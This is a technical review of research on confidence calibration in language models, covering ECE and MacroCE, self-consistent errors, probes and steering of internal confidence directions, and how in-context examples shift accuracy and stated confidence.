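Accuracy alone can't explain these differences, but how concentrated the model's answers are might. A model with no information about a question has no basis for favoring one answer, while a model with an outdated fact favors the outdated answer, perhaps as strongly as it once favored the right one. This is an inference from the pattern, and confirming it would require comparing how concentrated the answers were in each case. The finding also gives some reason to expect confidence to be better calibrated when a prompt supplies evidence, though worked examples may contain no evidence about the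 answer to the new question.

### More examples and two kinds of calibration error

In an older experiment, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of worked examples. Their paper, *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, mainly studies a prompting method in which the model lists relevant facts and their sources, reflects on them, and then answers. In an additional test with ordinary prompts, more examples lowered ECE but not a second measure, MacroCE. Their main model was a version of GPT-3, so the result is of historical interest, but it illustrates a problem that could affect any model.

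MacroCE (macro-average calibration error) treats full confidence as ideal for every right answer and zero confidence as ideal for every wrong one. It averages the error separately over right and wrong answers and then takes the mean of the two averages. If $c_R$ is the average confidence in right answers and $c_W$ the average confidence in wrong ones,

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{(1 - c_R) + c_W}{2} = \frac{1 - (c_R - c_W)}{2}.$$

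The second form shows that MacroCE depends only on the difference between the two averages. Raising or lowering every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it. A model that gives every answer the same confidence always gets a MacroCE of 0.5, however accurate it is.

The table applies this to the invented model from the earlier comparison of scores.

| Condition | Accuracy | $c_R$ | $c_W$ | ECE | MacroCE |
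|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, 0.9 throughout | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Examples, 0.9 throughout | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Examples, 0.95 throughout | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Examples, 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

In the second and third rows, ECE falls and MacroCE stays the same, as in the experiment. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that examples help with questions the model can answer, but may also raise its confidence on very hard questions that it still gets wrong. That would look something like the third row, where confidence in wrong answers rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But the second row, where only accuracy changes, fits the experiment's results just as well.

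If the conjecture is right, concentration could explain why. Examples show a model which answers are allowed and what form they take, which can narrow its choices even on questions it cannot solve. Saglam and Kalogerias suspected something similar when Qwen's confidence on the duplicates task rose far more than its accuracy. Telling the two cases apart would require tracking $c_R$ and $c_W$ separately as the number of examples grows.

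### Agreement as evidence

Defenders of consistency can reply that a model has no better basis for its confidence. Yax and colleagues argue that a model has direct access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth, and that training text full of errors can make a false belief as firm as a true one. They cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Basing confidence on consistency is sensible as long as most firm beliefs are true, though it sometimes produces high confidence in a false one.

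Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, provides some support for this view. He had eight open models answer each question eight times and compared plain majority voting with seven methods that give more weight to more confident answers. In 280 comparisons across five benchmarks, no weighted method beat the plain vote after he corrected for the number of tests, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. A simple count of agreeing answers was therefore hard to improve on for choosing between them. Other signals could still help judge whether the chosen answer is right. When all eight samples give the same wrong answer, no weighting can change the result, even if some other signal correctly marks the answer as doubtful.

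In simple tasks, concentration can even show which answers are mistakes. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models images and asked them to choose between two options, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They varied the strength of the evidence and measured the difference between the scores that determine the two options' probabilities. With only two options, a larger difference means a more concentrated answer. As the evidence got stronger, the difference grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong.

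This happens because strong evidence usually pushes a model well towards the right answer. The model then makes a mistake only if irrelevant details of the image tip it just over to the other side, so its preference for the wrong answer is slight. In complex visual reasoning, the score difference still helped to predict correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. This suggests roughly where consistency stops being a useful check. Low agreement between attempts exposes mistakes that come from noise, which tend to be hesitant and to vary, but it can miss mistakes that come from a false belief, which can be firm and repeatable. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that in research on people, too, agreement with oneself measures how reliable answers are, not whether they are valid, and is a built-in source of overconfidence.

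### When the agreed answer is wrong

Repeatable mistakes are where this view can be tested. Let $a$ be the agreement among a model's answers to a question, and $c$ its confidence on some measure that isn't itself calculated from agreement. In its strict form, the view implies that

$$E[c \mid a, \text{right}] = E[c \mid a, \text{wrong}],$$

with both sides rising as $a$ rises. Confidence should therefore rise with agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. If confidence followed what the model had learned, examples that made its answers more uniform but no more accurate should leave average confidence unchanged, unless the model had false assumptions about the task. A direct test would take questions that a model gets wrong both with and without examples, and check whether P(True) or stated confidence rises on those where the examples increase agreement.

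In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the equation but did not vary the context. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. For four models and two sets of general-knowledge and science questions, they measured how well several scores distinguished right answers from these errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

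| Score | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Trained probe of internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first row is expected, because Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their perfect agreement. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because nothing in the definition of P(True) or a probe forces it to do worse on repeated mistakes. We would expect this drop if these scores partly followed agreement. But agreement can't explain why P(True) stayed above 0.5 in every case and the probe stayed well above it, because the wrong answers already agreed as much as answers can. So confidence can't be strictly equated with agreement, and Yax and colleagues' suggestion that firm errors may be undetectable from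 inside the model looks too pessimistic, at least for a probe trained on similar questions.

From 3 billion to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, the frequency of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while varying errors became much less common. Self-consistent errors, which can't be detected by checking whether a model's answers agree, therefore made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

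Changing the context can have a similar effect without changing the weights. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so the only difference was whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning made the models more accurate. In all ten comparisons, it also made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 32B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Because a more accurate model makes its mistakes on different problems, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The effect remained in all nine comparisons with enough data.

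Text in the context can therefore raise accuracy while making the remaining errors look more settled. But the model wrote this text itself, so worked examples may not have the same effect. Some measures of confidence may also not rise with agreement. With the same 8B weights, higher answer probabilities were associated with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

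Stated confidence may depend more on whether a model will commit to an answer than on whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer questions and rate their confidence, then later asked them whether to show each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The numerical ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically 0.20 higher. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference was typically only 0.02.

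Token probabilities directly measure how concentrated a model's probability is on one answer, yet they predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence ratings did. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer but barely predicted whether the answer was right. Being ready to stand by an answer therefore differs from giving it most of the probability, and a prompt could change one without changing the other.

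## The view that the model holds the information but its report leaves it out

A third view holds that the model's internal state carries a usable estimate of whether it will be right, but its stated confidence doesn't convey that estimate. A dissociation may then be a failure of reporting. For instance, examples in a prompt could improve both the answers and the internal estimate while the stated confidence stays at 95%.

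The trained probe that Tan and colleagues used to catch repeated errors is some evidence for this view. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a starker case, in which the images given to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, were degraded. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even on very dim images where its accuracy was 0.22. An internal confidence score for the same answers still separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99.

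A model's stated probabilities can also be less well calibrated than its internal state. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for its stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe of its internal state.

### Extracting a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern of change across the numbers. If activations shift in one direction as accuracy rises and in another as stated confidence rises, we can measure the angle between the two directions.

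Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did this for Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Their questions came from MATH, two tests of general knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA), and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked only for a confidence rating and told the model not to solve the problem, and a joint prompt asked for both.

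They found the accuracy direction in three steps:

1. Have the model answer each question 50 times. The share of right answers is its accuracy on that question, $y_i$.
2. Record the activation $h_i$ at the last token of the answer-only prompt, before the model writes anything.
3. Find the weights $a$ and constant $b$ for which $a \cdot h_i + b$ best predicts $y_i$, with a penalty on large weights.

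The fitted formula is a linear probe, and its weights $a$ are the accuracy direction. The confidence direction $c$ comes from the same procedure, but with activations from the rating-only prompt and with the model's stated rating in place of $y_i$.

A simpler method takes the average activation for high-accuracy questions and subtracts the average for low-accuracy ones, then does the same for high and low confidence. With either method, the cosine similarity between the two directions is

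$$\cos(a, c) = \frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and higher accuracy moved them by (2, 0). If higher confidence moved them by (1, 1), the cosine would be 0.71. If it moved them by (0, 2), the cosine would be 0, and for (−1, 1) it would be −0.71. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

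At right angles, a push along one direction does not change the reading along the other. The two readings may still rise and fall together from question to question, because their correlation also depends on how activations vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation is

$$\text{corr} = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, c}{\sqrt{(a^\top \Sigma\, a)(c^\top \Sigma\, c)}}.$$

This equals the cosine only if activations vary equally and independently in every dimension, so a cosine of zero doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

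### Accuracy and confidence inside one model

Miao and Ungar's detailed results are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training. At layer 21, the accuracy probe's reading correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, about as expected for unrelated directions.

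To check whether the readings were still related, Miao and Ungar took several directions for each quantity and looked for the combinations that correlated best. The correlation peaked at 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers. Accuracy and stated confidence were therefore weakly related inside the model.

With the simpler method, the angle depended on the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine rose from about zero in the early layers to +0.26 at layer 21, an angle of about 75 degrees. With the joint prompt, the cosine was negative throughout, reaching −0.63 at layer 15, or about 129 degrees. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that the model misclassifies signs of effort as signs of engagement, which raises its confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

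That explanation is doubtful, because the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution. Miao and Ungar also say they always took activations from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning. At most, preparing to solve the problem could have interfered. Some of the change in angle may also come from how the prompts end. The rating-only prompt stops where the number should come, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer.

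### Steering the stated number

A direction found in this way might be a mere correlate of stated confidence. To find out, Miao and Ungar used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the confidence direction, scaled to the average length of an activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. To obtain $v$, they asked each question with 11 different notes about confidence, one of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong. They then took the average activation when the model gave a high rating and subtracted the average when it gave a low one. Comparing ratings of the same question removes differences in topic and difficulty.

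Stated confidence moved as intended. The table gives the results on MATH for the base models. Its last two columns show the ECE before and after a further procedure, which used the accuracy probe to set a target rating for each question and then steered the model's rating towards that target.

| Model | Stated confidence, $\alpha = -0.75$ | No steering | $\alpha = +0.75$ | ECE before | ECE after |
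|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18% | 45% | 86% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 65% | 99% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 66% | 93% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

A direction extracted from MATH also worked on the other datasets, though only weakly for Qwen. Directions from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poorly calibrated because the model fails to read out information it already has.

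The results support part of this conclusion. The activations did contain information about accuracy, and the model's stated confidence could have been much closer to that accuracy. But the researchers connected the two themselves, by training a probe on questions they had marked and then steering the stated confidence to match the probe's estimate. Steering would have moved it towards a bad estimate just as easily. The steering was also strong. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation. The steering direction came from notes telling the model how confident to be, so it may represent a manner of speaking more than any assessment of the question.

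### Stated confidence against logit confidence

Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities, which requires no trained probe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight classification tasks, each model chose from a fixed set of answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues calculated logit confidence over the allowed answers only.

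For these tasks, the prompts for base models always included two worked examples with ratings. The prompts for instruction-tuned models included an instruction about the format, with a sample rating of 2. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratings shown in the prompts but not the number of examples, so their results can't show how either kind of confidence changes as examples are added.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
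|---|---|---|
| Correlation of average stated and logit confidence | 0.2607 | −0.0048 |
| Mean correlation across individual questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Each data point in the first row is an average for one combination of model, task and prompt, so −0.0048 means that instruction-tuned models with higher average logit confidence did not state higher confidence on average. On individual questions, stated confidence was weakly correlated with token probabilities in both groups. This correlation was if anything slightly higher after instruction training, though the difference was not quite significant.

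Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the fact that many instruction-tuned models have token probabilities near 1 and give ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. They also describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, because if many internal states all produce a 9, the rating can't be used to distinguish them. Ratings that were more spread out correlated better with token probabilities but also tended to be further from them in absolute terms.

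Two identical ratings in the examples made the model's ratings bunch together, and very high sample ratings pushed them towards 8–10. Pairs such as 5 and 6 worked better. The model also learns from the examples how high its ratings should be, as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) tests.

In three models, an irrelevant opening remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised the average confidence rating from 8.43 to 8.65 and lowered the correlation between ratings and logit confidence from 0.27 to 0.18. Praise and criticism also raised ratings. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

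A weak correlation between logit confidence and ratings shows that the two measures differ, but it doesn't establish logit confidence as the true value that ratings should match. On MATH, Miao and Ungar found an ECE of 0.684 to 0.750 for token probabilities, far worse than for stated confidence. Kumaran, by contrast, found that token probabilities predicted correctness better than ratings did.

### When examples repair the readout

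A model can also hold information that it doesn't use in its answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and a small change made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe trained on arguments with other logical structures distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

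Most of this information had reached the output. The model answers "yes" when its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no". The difference between the scores was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". On average, the difference was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer would change.

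Four worked examples reduced this average to 0.01 standard deviations and raised accuracy to 82%. They largely preserved the order of the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the differences before and after. Subtracting a single constant, without any examples, raised accuracy to 81%. The examples apparently taught the model little logic and mainly corrected its bias towards "yes".

With two options, logit confidence depends only on how far the difference between their scores is from zero. That distance averaged 4.6 standard deviations at first, but it can average no more than one once the differences are centred on zero. Unless the examples also made the scores much more spread out, logit confidence must have fallen while accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. It would have fallen only because the model had been far too confident in "yes".

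In the experiment, the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the output scores for the smallest model, but only 0.008 higher for Qwen3-8B. In tasks with free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. A probe that beats stated confidence therefore may not have found anything missing from the output.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry. Its activations must represent the topic, since it has to write about equations or circles accordingly. A probe trained on those activations, with each answer labeled right or wrong, will learn that geometry predicts mistakes and will then predict them well, even if nothing inside the model connects geometry with failure. The probe gets that connection from the labels. An outsider can also use the labels to predict mistakes without looking inside the model,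 as calibrators built from the examples in a prompt do.

Results from the Chinese version of a task in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), in which models try to produce a target word, are a problem for probes. Four simple features of an item's difficulty predicted failure better than any probe of the model's internal state. The average failure rate of five other models on the same item also predicted failure better than any probe, and that rate can't reflect knowledge private to the model under test.

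Probes also often fail on datasets they weren't trained on. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 11 models and reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA. Probes trained on one dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, close to guessing. Training on several datasets raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The probes were much better than P(True) on common misconceptions, but no better on standard questions. So the case that models hold information their reports leave out is strongest where a widespread false belief makes the output misleading.

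Even information that a model clearly holds may not affect what it does. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, put a wrong intermediate result into chains of arithmetic. In all five model set-ups, a probe detected the wrong value with an AUROC above 0.98, but its output barely predicted whether the model would recover or give a wrong final answer. Stated confidence took only two values, and their error rates were indistinguishable.

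### Pushing on the internal estimate

If a model uses its internal estimate, changing the estimate should change its behaviour. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues tested this in *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), using Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. They collected 423 problems that a model had solved and 423 that it hadn't, and matched the two groups for topic and length so that a probe could not rely on either. A probe predicted success from the activation at the end of the question with 70–75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

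They then steered activations along the probe's direction. On hard mathematics problems, this raised the probe's average predicted chance of success from 0.04 to 0.97, but the models' accuracy stayed at 8.4%. On problems the models could usually solve, steering in the opposite direction lowered the prediction from 0.94 to 0.05, while accuracy went from 91.3% to 91.2%. The result was the same for logic puzzles, coding and planning.

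Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models' belief about success has no causal effect on their performance. They link this to a difference in complexity. By a standard measure, the model's activations effectively occupied 34 to 44 dimensions before it answered, but 16 to 18 while it worked on the solution. In their account, a small change in the larger space can't control what happens in the smaller one. The difference is suggestive, but they did not test whether it causes the lack of effect.

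The large change in the probe's prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe calculates $d \cdot h + b$ and converts it to a probability. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation gives

$$d \cdot (h + \alpha d) + b = d \cdot h + b + \alpha \lVert d \rVert^2,$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ will produce any prediction one likes, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything. The experiment can't distinguish a belief that has no influence from a direction that was never a belief in the first place.

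Raising a model's confidence is also unlikely to make it more skilled, because changing its estimate of whether it can solve a problem does not give it the solution. The estimate would probably instead affect whether the model declines to answer, checks its work or states a low rating. Sanyal and colleagues did not measure stated confidence, so their result is evidence against using the estimate to improve performance, but leaves open whether it could improve the model's report.

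Cho and colleagues did change behaviour by steering along a correctness direction, which shifted Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. On a question about a common misconception, the model may have both the true and the false answer available, and steering can change which one it gives. A hard mathematics problem needs a calculation that the model may be unable to do.

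### A faithful report of a poor judgement

The most detailed causal evidence suggests that, contrary to the reporting view, a model's stated confidence does convey the model's own assessment, at least when the rating comes after the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which mainly tests Gemma 3 27B, traces the rating to the activation at the line break just after the answer. When Google DeepMind researchers replaced that activation with one from a question the model had rated low, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in ratings, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10%.

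In the same experiments, probes could also detect correctness at positions where steering had no effect on the rating. Some of the information was therefore present without contributing to the report, so probing alone is not enough to show that the report uses what a probe detects.

The assessment that did contribute was only moderately accurate. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a signal at the same position correlated with stated confidence at 0.60 but with correctness at 0.46. Among wrong answers, its correlation with stated confidence was still 0.60. When the model was confidently wrong, its internal assessment also tended to be too favourable, so reporting it more faithfully would not have helped much.

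Miao and Ungar collected their ratings before the model answered, when this assessment did not yet exist. A model may leave out much of the information in its activations when it predicts its own success, yet report a mistaken judgement fairly faithfully after it answers.

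## Does confidence keep pace with accuracy as examples are added?

If confidence reflects what a model has learned, examples that raise accuracy should raise confidence by a similar amount. If it reflects how far the model has narrowed its choice of answers, examples could raise confidence more than accuracy. Researchers who vary the number of examples have mostly measured logit confidence, so their results are much more relevant to these two views than to the view that models fail to report what they know.

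The results seem to conflict. Kadavath and colleagues found a lower ECE with five examples than with none, but *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Hanlin Zhang, YiFan Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy and ECE often rose together. Although Zhang and colleagues used models that are now dated, they added examples a few at a time and ran useful controls.

### From zero to eight examples

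The models were versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. For every test question, the researchers randomly sampled up to eight examples from the training set. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer token. In classification tasks, they rescaled the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1.

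Some tasks were simple classification, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2) or whether a statement follows from a passage (RTE). Others were reasoning tasks, such as Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA, a set of school science questions. In the reasoning tasks, the examples included written explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before answering. The table gives results for LLaMA-30B.

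| Dataset | Accuracy, 0 shots | 1 shot | 8 shots | ECE, 0 shots | 1 shot | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| RTE | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.752 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| OpenBook QA | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.662 | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.191 |
| Commonsense QA | 0.356 | 0.586 | 0.653 | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.289 |

The first example made the largest difference to both scores. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues report that ECE usually rises and then falls, a pattern that is clear on SST-2 but not on Commonsense QA. The last Commonsense QA figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.140 across the ten runs.

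LLaMA-30B did little better than chance on SST-2 without examples, and a model that guesses with low confidence is well calibrated, so the low calibration errors at zero shots are not impressive. When any method makes such a model good at the task, the model's confidence has to rise a lot to match its accuracy, which creates more opportunity for miscalibration.

The paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent. For AGNews, a set of news stories to sort into four topics, two tables give nearly the same accuracy at eight shots (about 0.86), but one gives an ECE of 0.425 and the other 0.047. The first figure would mean that examples made calibration much worse than at zero shots, and the second that they made it much better. The general claim of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration is therefore less secure than the abstract suggests.

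The researchers also recorded the average probability of the answer token. On AGNews it rose from 0.214 with no examples to 0.821 with one, and on CB, a three-way task about whether a passage supports a statement, it rose from 0.193 to 0.566. Further examples changed it much less. If the probabilities had been rescaled to sum to one across CB's three options, the likeliest option would have at least a third, so the 0.193 can't be a rescaled figure. Much of the model's probability must have gone to words that were not options, so part of the jump in confidence came from learning what an answer looks like. Because these averages aren't rescaled, they are also unsuitable for comparison with the ECE figures.

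### The direction that ECE hides

A rising ECE can reflect growing underconfidence as well as growing overconfidence, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the signed gap alongside ECE. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues' tables don't include signed gaps, but accuracy and ECE together sometimes show the direction of the miscalibration.

Let $O$ be the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and $U$ the part from bins where it falls short, so that $\text{ECE} = O + U$. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a bin can't be overconfident by more than its share of wrong answers. If overall accuracy is $a$, then

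$$O \le 1 - a, \qquad U \ge \text{ECE} - (1 - a), \qquad \text{signed gap} = O - U \le 2(1 - a) - \text{ECE}.$$

On SST-2 with one example, LLaMA-30B had an accuracy of 0.930 and an ECE of 0.163. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of the ECE, so at least 0.093 comes from underconfidence. The next table gives the same limits for other numbers of examples.

| Shots | Accuracy | ECE | Most overconfidence | Least underconfidence | Highest signed gap |
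|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | +0.083 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.163 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −0.023 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.079 | −0.019 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.112 | 0.036 | 0.076 | −0.040 |
| 8 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.044 | −0.008 |

With one or more examples, the model was underconfident on average, although its confidence did rise with the first example. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was between 0.52 and 0.69 with no examples and between 0.77 and 0.91 with one. Confidence therefore rose by between 0.08 and 0.38, while accuracy rose by 0.32. Most likely, accuracy rose more than confidence with the first example, and confidence partly caught up as more were added. This would also explain why ECE rose and then fell.

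A second table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.339 on SST-2 with one example. If that figure is correct, the underconfidence was greater, at least 0.269. Mistral-7B, another model in the study, behaved similarly. One example raised its accuracy on SST-2 from 0.563 to 0.958 and its ECE from 0.058 to 0.133, of which at least 0.091 must be underconfidence.

On Commonsense QA, by contrast, ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.289 between zero and eight examples, even as accuracy rose from 0.356 to 0.653. Because 34.7% of the answers were still wrong, overconfidence could account for all of the final ECE or none of it. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues provide other evidence that the problem was overconfidence. In a random sample of 100 reasoning questions, larger models and longer prompts led to more confident answers, including more confident wrong ones. In one case, LLaMA-30B gave a probability of 0.97 to the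 answer that a curious person who was blind and paralysed would "go somewhere", when the correct answer was "analyse".

With no examples, mean confidence was at most 0.40. If all the error at eight shots was overconfidence, mean confidence had risen to about 0.94, an increase of at least 0.54, while accuracy rose by 0.30. This gives some support to Zhao and colleagues' conjecture that examples can raise confidence in answers that remain wrong.

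A single example may have brought confidence to a similar level on both tasks, leaving it too low for the easy task, SST-2, and too high for the hard one, Commonsense QA. With one example, mean confidence on SST-2 was between 0.77 and 0.91, and accuracy was 0.93. On Commonsense QA, mean confidence would have been about 0.82, again assuming that all the error was overconfidence, and accuracy was 0.59. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a related pattern in newer models, which became more overconfident as the researchers made a set of questions harder.

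This fits better with the view that confidence follows how settled the answer is than with the view that it follows what the model has learned. But the reasoning questions were also the only ones where the model wrote an explanation before answering, so some of the overconfidence may have come from the explanations and not from the number of examples. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that calibration worsened after a long explanation, and Althoubi's later experiments with reasoning mode showed that a model's own text can make its mistakes more uniform.

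### Repeating one example

Adding examples makes a prompt longer, repeats its format and gives more information about the task. To separate these effects, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B three kinds of prompt. The first repeated the text of a single example but included its label only once, the second repeated the text and label together, and the third used different examples, as usual.

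| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy minus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.501 |
| Text repeated 4 times | 0.784 | 0.283 | 0.501 |
| Text repeated 8 times | 0.775 | 0.274 | 0.501 |
| Text and label repeated 4 times | 0.895 | 0.395 | 0.500 |
| Text and label repeated 8 times | 0.903 | 0.403 | 0.500 |
| 4 different examples | 0.952 | 0.452 | 0.500 |
| 8 different examples | 0.961 | 0.462 | 0.499 |

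A longer prompt did not by itself improve accuracy. Repeating the labelled example raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, although the second copy adds no information about the task. The repetition may have made the format clearer, or the model may have treated each copy as new evidence. Adding different examples raised accuracy more, which suggests that the model also used the new information in them.

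The researchers conclude that the trade-off persists in all these conditions, because ECE rose whenever accuracy did. With eight different examples, at least 0.423 of the error is underconfidence. With repeated text, ECE is not enough to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. At eight repetitions, at least 0.049 of the error is underconfidence, but the rest could be either.

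The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives accuracy minus ECE, which is 0.50 in every row to within about 0.001. A simple possible explanation is that the model's mean confidence stayed at 0.50 and it was never overconfident in any bin. Its ECE would then be $a - 0.5$, as in Yang and colleagues' example of a model with constant confidence, and would rise one for one with accuracy.

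If so, the examples changed accuracy without changing confidence, which would be a clear dissociation. It would also be strange, because 0.50 is the lowest confidence a model can have in its preferred answer on a task with two options. A model that was right 96% of the time would have been treating the options as almost equally likely. A fault in how the researchers extracted or rescaled the probabilities would produce the same numbers, so the controls are poor evidence about confidence, although they are good evidence about what raises accuracy.

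### Does further training change the pattern?

The first example, which showed the LLaMA base models what to do, changed their results the most. A model that already follows instructions has less to learn from that example. On SST-2, one example raised Llama 2-7B's accuracy from 0.530 to 0.754 and its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.018 to 0.180. With eight examples, the ECE fell to 0.040. The chat version's accuracy rose from 0.867 to 0.951 with one example. Its ECE stayed between 0.032 and 0.044 throughout.

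The absence of a bump there does not mean tuned models are better calibrated in general. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning LLaMA on instructions, conversations or human preferences improved accuracy but harmed calibration, especially on reasoning tasks. Later studies disagree about whether tuning harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and also found that tuning raised both accuracy, by 3.7% on average, and ECE, by 13.1%. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is, raised ECE by a further 2.74%.

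*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose, found that tuning did not generally worsen calibration. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.173 to 0.066 after instruction training. The choice of task evidently matters much, and results from base models may not hold for assistants, or the reverse.

Poor calibration also occurs when models are fine-tuned, which changes their weights. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with and without fine-tuning in an instruction-tuned model. They found miscalibration with every learning method when labelled data were scarce. A handful of examples may be too few to establish how often the model is right, however it learns from them.

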